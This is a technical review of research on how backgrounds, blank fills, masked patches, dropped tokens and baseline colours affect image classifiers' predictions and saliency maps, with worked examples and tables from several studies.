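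The same study shows how different real scenery is from a plain background. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and used an image generator to fill the gaps with more of the surrounding scene. The six representative models still predicted the missing object's class correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. About 25 per cent of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes that networks treat as most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the class labels between backgrounds.

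Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into 260 of these scenes, producing 953,862 images. They ranked the combinations by how much the class of the inserted object differed from the class originally shown in the scene, which they measured by comparing the weights that ten trained networks use to score the two classes. All 35 models became less accurate as the difference grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the most similar and most dissimilar combinations, and 9.9 points of that fall remained after the researchers controlled for the position and size of the object and for the difficulty of individual objects and scenes. Also controlling for visible jumps in colour and brightness at the object's edge barely changed the trend.

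The trend held on average but not for every scene. In 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy was unrelated to the difference or tended to rise with it. Scenes of nature usually made mismatched objects harder to recognise, but scenes with people, buildings or furniture more often had the opposite effect. Bersch and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that people expect fewer kinds of object in natural settings and that the photographs may reflect this.

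In some of the images that one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, misclassified, many patches still pointed to the correct class in the final layer, but the extra token that determines the prediction did not. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7 per cent of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the top class with the runner-up, based partly on how compactly the supporting patches were grouped, corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct predictions wrong. The researchers designed and tested the rule on the same images, so it might do less well on others. Still, the result suggests that background patches can outweigh object evidence that the network has already extracted. Patches of flat colour also feed into the extra token, so they could have a similar effect, but these images had natural backgrounds and therefore don't test this.

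### Natural scenery compared with grey

Since natural scenery is strong evidence, a plain background may be less harmful than the wrong scene. Li (2026) compared the two in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li cut out 100 objects for each of eight labels from photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and placed every object on plain grey and on eight types of natural background: sky, trees, concrete walls, grass, snow, sea, buildings and clouds. Li centred all the objects and scaled them to the same length, so the background was the main thing that varied.

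Li took 40 ImageNet classifiers, one from each of 40 architecture families, divided them into two equally strong halves, and used one half to compare natural backgrounds with grey. Average accuracy was lower on the natural background than on grey for 58 of the 64 combinations of object and natural background. The average difference over all 64 was about 11 points. For the other six, accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher than on grey, a difference that a different choice of photographs could produce.

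| Object label | ImageNet classes counted | Average change from grey | Worst background | Best background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | −14.2 points | Concrete wall, −21.0 | Sea, −9.4 |
| Bus | 3 | −9.1 | Concrete wall, −16.0 | Trees, −3.7 |
| Dog | 118 | −0.4 | Building, −2.1 | Snow and sea, +0.4 |
| Truck | 7 | −9.6 | Sea, −21.4 | Sky, −0.5 |
| Cat | 7 | −14.0 | Grass, −23.9 | Concrete wall, −2.0 |
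| Aeroplane | 1 | −29.8 | Building, −51.3 | Clouds, −4.2 |
| Horse | 1 | −8.0 | Concrete wall, −14.5 | Trees, −0.8 |
| Train | 1 | −1.9 | Sea, −3.8 | Building, +1.3 |

Li mainly wanted to find combinations of object and background that would also be difficult for other classifiers. Li used the first half of the classifiers to find the hardest way of giving each object label a different background, then tested the other half on new photographs, leaving out classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably when an object was pasted back onto its own surroundings. The remaining 14 scored 43.7 per cent on the hardest set of combinations and 50.3 per cent on random ones. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet usually lost the most accuracy. Classifiers trained on additional photographs lost less than those trained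 on ImageNet alone.

Buildings were the worst background for aeroplanes, even though they appear in 37 per cent of COCO's aeroplane photographs. COCO was not the classifiers' main training collection, and a building behind an aircraft on a runway looks different from one that fills the frame. Even so, a simple count of how often objects and backgrounds appear together would not have predicted this result, so such counts are an unreliable guide to the associations a classifier has learned.

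Grey may not be a neutral background, even though it had an advantage over scenery. Aeroplanes were recognised slightly more often against grey than against sky and clouds, which one would expect to help. The pasted sky may have contained distracting texture, or plain grey may resemble an overcast sky and so be evidence for an aeroplane. Li did not test images of grey alone, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. Li also used only one shade of grey and no other colour.

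The scoring method also hides part of the effect. The classifiers calculated probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but Li counted only the 147 that belong to one of the eight labels. Li added up the probabilities of each label's classes and took the label with the highest total as the answer. If a classifier gives an aeroplane on grey a probability of 0.6 for matchstick, 0.05 for the aeroplane class and less than 0.05 for each of the other seven labels, the answer counts as correct. A grey background could therefore make any of the other 853 classes more probable without lowering the measured accuracy.

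Adding up probabilities also favours labels that cover many classes. A classifier that gave every class a probability of 0.001 would give 0.118 to dog, 0.009 to car and 0.001 to aeroplane, so it would label every picture "dog". This may partly explain why the background had almost no effect on the results for dogs. It can't explain all the differences between labels, because the results for aeroplane, horse and train differ widely even though each label covers a single class.

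### A diffusion classifier and CLIP

How much a model's performance drops when the background is removed also depends on how the model chooses a class. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to classify images. Stable Diffusion 2, for instance, can generate an image from a text description because it has learned to predict the noise in a noisy picture. To classify a photograph, a researcher adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise several times, each time with a different class name as the description. The classifier chooses the class name that gives the smallest prediction error. CLIP instead converts the photograph and each description into lists of numbers and chooses the description whose list is closest to the photograph's.

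In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a version of CLIP that processes text in the same way. They used 525 photographs from 20 classes and removed the backgrounds with a separate program. They also tested versions of the photographs with the original background altered to conflict in colour or texture.

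| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |
| Altered colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |

Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's score by about 10 points but changed OpenCLIP's by the equivalent of only two of the 525 photographs. Both models did worse with an altered background than with none, which fits Li's finding that objects were usually easier to recognise on grey than in natural scenery.

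Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's sensitivity to the way it adds up errors over the whole picture. A large background can contribute more to the total than a small object. Errors were greater on the background than on the object when a background was present, but greater on the object after the background was removed. The blank area therefore contributed less error than the scenery had. Even small errors there can still affect the result if they differ between class names, because the classifier chooses a class by comparing total errors.

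The study does not state what colour replaced the background, and it tested only one replacement. The 10-point fall could come from the loss of useful scenery, from the new colour or from mistakes in cutting out the object. The OpenCLIP result is easier to interpret, because replacing the background had almost no net effect on accuracy for these 20 classes when the object was intact.

### How a colour can matter without changing accuracy

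These experiments count against a large effect of background colour when the whole object is visible. If black backgrounds often overrode the evidence from an intact object and white ones did not, Bersch and colleagues should have found a clear difference in accuracy. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score.

Suppose a model has three classes and, with no influence from the background, scores a photograph of a husky at 12 for husky, 8 for wolf and 2 for matchstick. The softmax gives husky a probability of 98.2 per cent. If a black background adds 4 to the matchstick score, the probability of husky falls only to 98.0 per cent and the prediction doesn't change. But if the dog is also removed, and the scores for husky and wolf both fall to 3, the same 4 points raise the probability of matchstick from 16 to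 91 per cent. The example assumes that the background adds the same amount whether or not the dog is there, which may not be true of a real network. It shows how a model could recognise objects equally well on black and white backgrounds and still respond strongly to a blank black image.

Equal accuracy can also hide different errors. A model might misclassify the same 25 of 100 objects on black and white backgrounds, but call them matchsticks on black and envelopes on white. Its accuracy would be 75 per cent on both, even though each colour clearly favours a class. The misclassified objects could also differ between backgrounds, as long as their number is the same.

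Li's check on pasting shows that this happens in practice, even when the background barely changes. One network, FBNet-C, classified 800 photographs before and after Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings. The network changed its label for 30 photographs, but its accuracy stayed the same because ten correct answers became wrong and ten wrong answers became correct. There might have been more changes if the network could have chosen from all 1,000 classes.

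An experimenter could measure the effect of colour more directly by placing the same objects on several colours and recording the change in every class score, not just whether the top class was correct. If the colour matters, black and white should raise the scores of different classes. The experimenter could also check whether the classes that gain on black are the ones that score highest for an entirely black image. Even small changes would matter, because predictions are hardest for a colour to influence when the object is intact. When a fill covers part of the object, as in experiments with scattered masks, there is less evidence for the correct class, so the same change in scores may be enough to alter the prediction.

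## Experiments that blank out parts of an image

Jain and colleagues, who introduced the term missingness bias, measured it on every fifth photograph in ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in total. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, removed more and more of them, and recorded how the predictions changed.

The researchers compared two networks of similar size. They removed squares from the images by painting them black for ResNet-50 and by dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They removed the squares at random, from most to least relevant, or from least to most relevant. They ranked the squares with a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50 and used the same ranking for both networks. The ranking is rough, but regions with high scores tend to be in the foreground.

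### How ResNet-50's predictions changed

When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each photograph, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a handful of unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The photographs came about equally from all 1,000 classes, so the predictions should have been spread fairly evenly too. Losing content makes errors more common, but doesn't explain why they would be concentrated in a few classes.

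The researchers measured the spread of predictions with entropy, which is highest when every class is predicted equally often. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If one class received half of all predictions and the others shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 4.1. The entropy of ResNet-50's predictions fell sharply as the researchers blacked out more squares of the image, whatever order they used. ViT-S's predictions stayed roughly uniform across classes.

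Jain and colleagues also counted how often the predicted class changed. ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when they blanked out the least relevant squares first. Removing these squares should have had little effect if the only problem was the loss of useful content. ViT-S kept its original prediction for most photographs even with large parts blanked out.

A changed prediction can be reasonable, such as "ball" when squares cover a dog but not the ball beside it. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how closely each new prediction was related to the original one, using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. Two dog breeds are close together in this hierarchy, while a dog and a maze are far apart. They averaged this similarity over the photographs whose prediction had changed. With a quarter of the image covered, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely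 unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S's remained related.

ResNet-50 classified the flatworm photograph as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares the researchers removed. ViT-S classified it as either a flatworm or a sea slug.

### Whether the colour or the pattern misled the network

The shift towards mazes and crosswords could come from the pattern of the squares or from their colour. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other fills: the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image, and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black squares. The last fill is not uniform, so missingness bias in ResNet-50 does not require the squares to be black or a single colour.

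This doesn't rule out an effect of colour, because entropy, flips and WordNet similarity measure how much predictions change, but not which classes are predicted more often. Counting how often each class is predicted under each colour would settle this.

Blurring the squares instead of painting them reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A blurred region still shows some of its original content, and Jain and colleagues could roughly recognise many photographs even when the whole image was blurred. The improvement may therefore come from this remaining content rather than from a more neutral fill.

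The bias appeared with squares 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide, but was weaker when the squares were very large. Large squares create much less border between black and visible areas. If half of the 196 small squares are blacked out at random, the border averages about 2,900 pixels. With squares 56 pixels wide, it averages about 720 pixels, and a single block covering half the image has a border of only 224 pixels. Larger squares also leave larger pieces of the photograph intact, so either fewer artificial edges or less fragmentation of the object could explain the weaker bias.

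The effect does not require a regular grid either. Jain and colleagues divided photographs into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. Blacking out 50 superpixels in images that had more than 130 still affected ResNets significantly. The same pattern of results appeared in ResNet-18, Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. Together, these checks make the colour black an unlikely main cause, but they do not separate the effect of the borders from that of breaking up the object.

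### Dropping tokens instead of painting pixels

Token dropping avoids the need for a fill. It works as follows:

1. The vision transformer converts the photograph into 196 patch tokens as usual, including their position numbers.
2. The researcher deletes the tokens of the unwanted patches. If half of them go, 98 patch tokens remain, together with the extra token used for classification.
3. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so a patch from the bottom right corner still counts as being there.
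4. The rest of the network processes this smaller set in the normal way.

Jain and colleagues drop a whole token even when the region to be removed covers only part of its patch, so the transformer loses slightly more of the image than a network given the image with that region blacked out.

Removing tokens adds no colour or painted edge to the computation, but it may still have side effects. In self-attention, the weights a token gives to all the tokens add up to one. If four tokens have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the researcher drops the first, the others rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. This changes the mixture in a way the network may not have encountered in training. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the outline of the gap, which is a possible mask cue.

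The main comparison changed the network and the removal method at the same time. An appendix to the paper helps to separate them by adding a ViT-S with blacked-out pixels:

| Network | Removal method | Missingness bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Black squares | Strongest |
| ViT-S | Black squares | Much weaker |
| ViT-S | Dropped tokens | Weakest |

This order held for the class shift, the flips and the WordNet similarity. Much of the advantage came from the network itself, because it was already present when both networks received black squares. Dropping tokens improved the results further.

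ViT-S and ResNet-50 differed in more than self-attention. Jain and colleagues used the same basic cropping and flipping of training images for both networks but otherwise trained them differently. The black squares also lined up exactly with ViT-S's patches, so every token was either entirely black or entirely intact, whereas ResNet-50's filters slid across the borders and mixed black with visible pixels. Shifting the black squares by half a patch would show how much ViT-S had benefited from this alignment.

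In another experiment, they removed people instead of random squares. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list all the objects in photographs from COCO, then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, except where they overlapped the box around another object. To compare the lists before and after, ignoring people, they divided the number of labels on both lists by the number on either. If a network listed a dog, a car and a frisbee before, but a dog, a car and a bench afterwards, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. ViT-S's lists changed less when the researchers dropped tokens than ResNet-50's did when they blacked the people out. Some change may be legitimate, since a person is a clue to nearby objects, but the same people were removed for both networks.

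### Tests on newer vision transformers

A vision transformer can still show a clear bias when image patches are blacked out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested ViT-B/16, a larger model than ViT-S, after training it further on medical images. When they blacked out parts of brain scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

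Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicted each class for masked and unmasked images. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the frequencies are identical. For one of their three collections of medical images, it was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 when the model ignored the patches through attention masking (equivalent to token dropping), and 0.097 with patches of the average colour. If a model predicted four classes equally often before masking and favoured one of them afterwards, these divergences would mean that the favoured class's share had risen from 25 per cent to about 52, 51 and 45 per cent, respectively.

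The difference between black and the average colour is direct evidence that colour can matter, because the patches were chosen the same way and only the fill changed. The small benefit of attention masking is harder to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' results. One reason may be that a medical class often stands for the absence of disease. If a mask covers the only sign of disease, "healthy" is the right answer given what remains, so the measure rises even if the removal method is neutral. The low value for the average colour doesn't prove that this colour is neutral, since a bias toward "tumour" could cancel part of the shift. Testing only images in which the whole tumour stays visible would separate the loss of evidence from the bias of the removal method.

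*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares the two removal methods on ordinary photographs through examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassified but vision transformers with dropped tokens classified correctly. The examples agree with the 2022 results, but don't show how often this happens. Kang and colleagues used token dropping for a different purpose, to find which of a photograph's 196 tokens a prediction depended on. They removed one token at a time and treated each removal as true absence.

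Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, tested that assumption on eight recent vision transformers, including three sizes of DINOv3 and the image-text model SigLIP 2. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each divided into 441 patches, and trained a simple classifier on each model's output. For each photograph, they made 1,000 random selections, each keeping a tenth of the patch tokens. They estimated each token's importance by comparing the probability of the original prediction with and without it. They did this before the first layer and at three later points in the network.

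Seven of the models ranked the tokens similarly at every depth, with average correlations between 0.75 and 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. SigLIP 2 was the exception, with a correlation of 0.28. When Wyatt and colleagues kept only the most important quarter of DINOv3's tokens, its predictions matched the original ones about 98 per cent of the time.

They trace the difference to "sink" tokens, which have unusually large values and hold information about the whole image. Most vision transformers have extra tokens that can do this, and researchers normally keep them when they drop patches. SigLIP 2 has none, so its sinks form on ordinary patches, often in the background. Removing such a patch deletes this stored information along with the patch's own content. Protecting the five tokens with the largest values from removal reduced the importance assigned to areas outside the object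 by up to 62 per cent. When the researchers removed DINOv3's extra tokens, its predictions collapsed.

Dropping tokens is therefore not neutral in every model or at every depth. Jain and colleagues dropped them before the first self-attention layer, which is safer than dropping them later because the network has not yet stored shared information on any patch. Dropping them early also removes their content more completely, because after a few layers the remaining tokens have already absorbed some of it.

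The same issue arises with models that answer questions about images. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of removing image regions for one such model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and prefers attention masking because black pixels "still carry information". One of its alternatives, "patch drop", is a fill despite its name, because it replaces tokens with those of a black or grey image.

None of these four studies repeats the class-shift experiment with black squares on a recent convolutional network, such as ConvNeXt. The shift towards mazes and crosswords is therefore well supported for the networks of 2022 and earlier, but it is unclear how strongly it affects newer convolutional networks.

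### Confident predictions from a few pixels

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what to cover at random or by relevance, but the network's response can also guide the choice. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain (a different Jain) and colleagues (2021) looked for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels that is enough for a confident prediction when a fill covers everything else. They repeatedly covered the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, replacing it with the average pixel value. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used a faster method that covers many pixels at a time.

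On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels each, convolutional networks needed on average less than 5 per cent of the pixels to reach 99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9 per cent to reach 90 per cent confidence. Many of these pixels lay along the borders of the photograph. In a picture of a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person. Four people classifying CIFAR-10 images from the chosen 5 per cent of pixels got 19.2 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

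The researchers compared chosen pixels with random ones. They also trained new networks on images with the same kind of mask. These are the accuracies for ResNet-20:

| Pixels kept | Trained on full photographs | Trained on images with the same kind of mask |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.52% | – |
| Chosen 5% | 92.48% | 92.49% |
| Random 5% | 9.98% | 50.25% |

The fill cannot have supplied the correct answers by itself, because it was the same for the chosen and random pixels. In the bottom row, a specially trained network was right half the time from a random 5 per cent of the pixels, but the ordinary network did no better than guessing. The ordinary network therefore failed not only because content was lost, but also because it could not use the remaining pixels when the fill surrounded them.

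The chosen pixels could provide evidence through their colours or through the pattern of their positions. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search guided by the network's confidence may find an arrangement that happens to suit that network. The chosen sets transferred poorly to other networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own sets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but another copy trained from different random starting weights reached 25.8 per cent on them. Results for two other types of network were similar, at 29.2 and 27.5 per cent.

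Carter and colleagues argue that the chosen pixels nevertheless contain real regularities of the dataset, because new networks trained on them could classify new images almost perfectly. This worked even when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to choose the pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent accuracy after training on the chosen 10 per cent of pixels. However, the search for these pixels was designed to preserve the first network's prediction, so their arrangement may encode that prediction, and a new network could learn from the arrangement. Keeping the pixels' positions but replacing their colours with those from another photograph would test this.

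A more basic problem is that the method can find pixels that support a class chosen at random. In a supplement to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) applied it to a vision transformer, using four random ImageNet photographs and five random classes: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. For all 20 combinations, they found a set of pixels that gave the random class a probability above 90 per cent. Given only some of the pixels from a photograph of a carton, the model predicted "gibbon" with 97.9 per cent confidence.

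Chefer and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for a change to the input that forces a chosen output. The transformer did not classify the full photograph as a gibbon, so pixels that are sufficient for a class may not have contributed to the original prediction. This weakens the claim that Inception v3 recognises pizzas by their tables, but not the finding that networks can be highly confident about images that mean nothing to people.

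Neither experiment shows that the fill colour favours a particular class. With the same fill and the same photograph, the search could reach any of five unrelated classes, so the different results must have come from the selected pixels and their arrangement. A colour that strongly favoured some class might make that class easier to reach, which could be tested by running the search with several colours and comparing how many pixels each class needed.

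### Erased backgrounds in chest X-rays

A uniform region can also become informative when every training image has one. Medical researchers sometimes erase everything outside the organ of interest so that a classifier cannot use labels or other marks around it. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tested this on X-rays of people with COVID-19, people with pneumonia and healthy people. One network located the lungs and erased the rest of the image, and a second, DenseNet121, classified what was left.

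Erasing the background improved classification of X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training images. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.645, compared with 0.546 for the same kind of classifier trained on full X-rays. A network trained to ignore the background, without erasing it, scored 0.773.

Saliency maps in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) suggested a reason for this gap. The classifier of segmented X-rays focused on the shape of the erased background and the borders of the lungs. Bassi et al. think it had learned rules based on the lungs' shape and position, which worked less well for images from other hospitals. The effect was less noticeable for photographs of 120 dog breeds, where erasing the background worked about as well as training the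 network to ignore it.

The classifier may have used the outline of the erased area, which varied between images. The colour of the area is unlikely to have been the clue, because it would not distinguish the classes if the researchers erased all backgrounds in the same way. The COVID-19 X-rays came from a hospital in Italy and the others from one in California, and any difference in how the hospitals positioned patients could have affected the outline of the lungs. The classifier would then have learned to associate the shape of the erased area's edge with a class.

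The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from saliency maps, which can be misleading. A stronger test would paint the lungs a flat grey as well, leaving only a silhouette. If the classifier still identified the class more often than chance, that would show that the outline alone is informative. Swapping outlines between X-rays from different classes while keeping the lung tissue would then show how much the classifier relied on the outline.

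The researchers did test the classifier trained on segmented X-rays on the full images, and its score fell from 0.645 to 0.217. With the mix of cases in this test, a classifier that always answered "COVID-19" would score about 0.213. The network had not been trained on real anatomy outside the lungs, just as ResNet-50 had not been trained on black squares. The result also fits the experiments of Islam and colleagues, in which networks could handle a plain surround when they had trained on it.

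### Why scattered squares do more harm than plain backgrounds

Black squares seem to harm classification far more than plain backgrounds do. When the squares covered only a quarter of the image, ResNet-50's predictions became largely unrelated to its original ones. Plain backgrounds behind whole objects lowered the accuracy of Bersch and colleagues' models by only 12 to 16 points.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. A flip includes changes from one wrong class to another, which do not affect accuracy. Bersch and colleagues also tested many models that were newer and stronger than those Jain and colleagues tested. But the images differ in more important ways. A cut-out object has a single outline and all its parts, while scattered squares add an artificial edge around every group of covered squares, form a pattern of their own, and cut the object into disconnected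 pieces.

Two results suggest that the loss of content is not the main reason. The first is the 40-point gap between ordinary and specially trained networks in Carter and colleagues' experiment with random pixels. The second is from Wyatt and colleagues, who kept tokens in square blocks because keeping the same number of scattered tokens generally changed the prediction too little. Scattered removal therefore had relatively little effect on these transformers' predictions when it left no painted edges. This is not a direct comparison, because the transformers differ from ResNet-50 in many other respects.

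To separate the causes, an experimenter could test the same networks on the same photographs, cover the same share of each image wherever possible, and change one thing at a time:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Put scattered squares only on the background | Do the edges and pattern cause errors when the whole object is visible? |
| Hide the same share of the object with one block or with scattered squares | Does scattering add to the harm of losing content? |
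| Keep the squares in place and change their colour | Do different colours favour different classes? |
| Keep the squares in place and soften their edges | Do sharp borders provide the evidence? |
| Put black squares on plain grey, with no photograph | Does the pattern alone produce "maze" or "crossword puzzle"? |

If black squares on plain grey strongly favour crossword puzzles but an entirely black image doesn't, the pattern is a better explanation than the colour. Jain and colleagues came closest to the first test when they removed the least relevant squares first. ResNet-50's predictions still flipped rapidly, which suggests that the squares can cause errors while much of the object is visible. However, they chose the order using a saliency map instead of an outline of the object, so some of the early squares may have covered important parts of it.

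## How uniform baselines and fills distort saliency maps

Blank regions can change a model's predictions, and many saliency methods compute their maps from such changes. A map may therefore mix the effect of the blank region with the effect of the photograph. Integrated gradients starts its calculation from a whole blank image, called the baseline, while occlusion, LIME and optimised masks cover part of the photograph with a blank fill. A map gives each pixel or region a number, called its credit for the class score.

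### Integrated gradients and the baseline's score

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients with this formula:

creditᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*F* is the model's output for one class, *x* is the photograph, *b* is the baseline, and *i* indexes one colour channel of one pixel. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the output's average sensitivity to that channel's value along this line.

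A pixel with exactly the baseline's colour gets no credit, however strongly the output depends on it, because its sensitivity is multiplied by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, which is zero in every channel. Pixels close to the baseline's colour also tend to get little credit, because this difference is small.

The credits also sum to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score, a property known as completeness. To see why, let *g*(α) be the output for the blended image, so that *g*(0) = *F*(*b*) and *g*(1) = *F*(*x*). By the chain rule, the rate at which *g* changes is the sum, over all pixels and channels, of (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) times the sensitivity to *x*ᵢ. Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*). Adding up each term separately gives the credits, so they have the same total.

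Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for a class, a black baseline scores 0.40 and another baseline scores 0.05. The credits add up to 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40) with the black baseline and 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05) with the other. The map made with the black baseline therefore leaves out the 0.40 that the class receives from black alone.

A model with only two inputs shows what this can conceal. Let *o* be the brightness of an object and *s* the brightness of its surroundings, each from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the class score be 0.40 + 0.50*o* − 0.85*s*. A white object on black surroundings scores 0.90. The model is linear, so its sensitivities are the same all along the path, and integrated gradients gives these credits:

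| Baseline | Baseline's score | Credit for object | Credit for surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Middle grey | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.675 |
| White | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The saliency map marks only the object when the baseline is black and only the surroundings when it is white. The model uses both, and the dark surroundings are stronger evidence than the object when compared with a white baseline. With a black baseline, the map leaves the surroundings unmarked because the baseline is equally dark there.

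Sundararajan and colleagues considered a black image a natural neutral baseline for object recognition, and advised developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. If it is, one can ignore the baseline and read the credits as shares of the photograph's own score. The black baseline in this example would fail the check. On the VGG19 network that Lerma and Lucas tested, black would pass for nearly every class, since even the most probable class had a probability of only 0.076.

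Passing the check does not determine how credit is divided between pixels. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that baselines can be neutral for the network and still produce very different maps. The two-input model has many baselines with a score of exactly zero. One, with a black object and surroundings of brightness 0.47, gives the object a credit of 0.50 and the surroundings 0.40. Another, with an object of brightness 0.9 and white surroundings, gives the object 0.05 and the surroundings 0.85, for the same total of 0.90.

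In a real network, the sensitivities also change along the path, so the baseline's colour affects both factors in the formula. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, charts the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as a black image turns into a photograph. The score of the correct class rises early and then flattens, so most of the credit accumulates while the image is still very dark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to zero baselines because the early part of the path can lie outside the range of the training data, where nothing has constrained the model's sensitivities.

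### Objects with the baseline's colour

Pixels of the baseline's colour receive no credit, which matters most when they belong to the object. In one of Sturmfels and colleagues' photographs, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit under a black baseline. Readers of the article can choose another baseline colour and see pixels of that colour lose their credit instead. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a black camera. The effect follows from the formula for any model, so establishing it does not require a large sample.

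A black baseline could mislead a doctor. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, studied a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and two harmless conditions. They rejected a black baseline because melanomas are often dark, so the diseased areas would barely differ from the baseline and would get little credit. They argued this from the formula and used random noise instead, without measuring how much credit a black baseline would have hidden.

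Suppose a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.1, a healthy skin pixel has a brightness of 0.7, and the model is equally sensitive to both, whichever baseline is used. With a black baseline, the healthy skin gets seven times as much credit as the lesion. With a white baseline, the lesion differs from the baseline by 0.9 and the skin by 0.3, so the lesion gets three times as much credit as the skin.

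White baselines have the same weakness. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) used a white baseline for a classifier of house numbers because many of the photographs had a white background. White seems a sensible way to represent the absence of a dark digit on a white wall, but the collection also contains white digits on dark backgrounds. For these, the maps marked the edges of the digits and not their interiors. The maps would lack credit inside these digits whether or not the network recognises digits by their outlines, so they don't show that it does.

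In some medical images, the sign of disease is a lack of signal. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) discuss recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, which show a wave of muscle contraction when a healthy person swallows. In some patients the wave is absent and the recording has low values in its place. An all-zero baseline is close to those values, so it suppresses credit in the region where the baseline and the diseased recording should differ most. This could happen even if the baseline has a low score for the disease, so they argue that a low score is not enough to make a baseline medically meaningful.

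A saliency map can also miss a uniform patch that has the baseline's colour. Sturmfels and colleagues added a patch to the top left corner of MNIST digits and set its brightness according to the digit, from black for 0 through intermediate greys to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Their map, which averaged the credits over many baselines drawn from the training images, marked the corner. A map made with a black baseline could not have marked it for a 0, because the patch is already black, even though that blackness is strong evidence for the answer.

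That example also shows the danger of judging a map by eye. The outline of the digit looked like a better explanation than the marked corner, but a simple edge detector can draw that outline without using the network. A black baseline might likewise produce a convincing picture of a digit by leaving out the patch the network relied on.

### Comparisons between baselines

Besides a black baseline, Sturmfels and colleagues tried a blurred copy of the photograph, two kinds of random noise, samples of the training images, and an image in which each pixel differed as much as possible from the same pixel in the photograph. They displayed maps for only four photographs, which is enough to show that the baseline can matter but not how often it changes a conclusion.

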